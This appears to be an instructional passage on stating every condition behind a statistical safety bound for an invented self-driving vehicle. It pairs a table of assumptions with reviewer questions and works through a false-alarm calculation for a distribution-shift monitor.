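Anyone reporting a bound should state every condition it depends on. The table shows possible entries for the invented vehicle's bound of 0.073, each with a question a reviewer could ask.

| Item | Example entry | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1 for a collision during the run, 0 otherwise | Does it include the harms that matter? |
| Population | Daytime runs on mapped streets in the new district | Are the hardest streets included? |
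| Ambiguity set | Total variation ball of radius 0.05 around the test course | Does it allow conditions missing from the tests? |
| Reason for the radius | A survey indicating that at most 5% of runs will differ from those on the course | Can someone else repeat the survey? |
| Confidence level | 95% for the collision rate on the course, with the radius assumed | What if the radius is also an estimate? |
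| Horizon | One run of 50 steps | How many runs make up a day's work? |
| Controllers covered | The tested planner, with no changes | Has the software changed since the test? |
| Response to an alarm | Slow down, then stop at the roadside | Has anyone tested the response in traffic? |

The response to an alarm has to take false alarms into account. Suppose 1% of frames are unfamiliar, and a monitor flags 95% of these and 5% of the familiar ones. Then only about 16% of its alarms are genuine, and a vehicle that stopped abruptly at each one could cause rear-end collisions. The engineers might have it slow down after one flagged frame and pull over only if the flags persist. An alarm from the run-by-run test is evidence against the radius itself, so the company should withdraw the bound until it has data that justify a new one.
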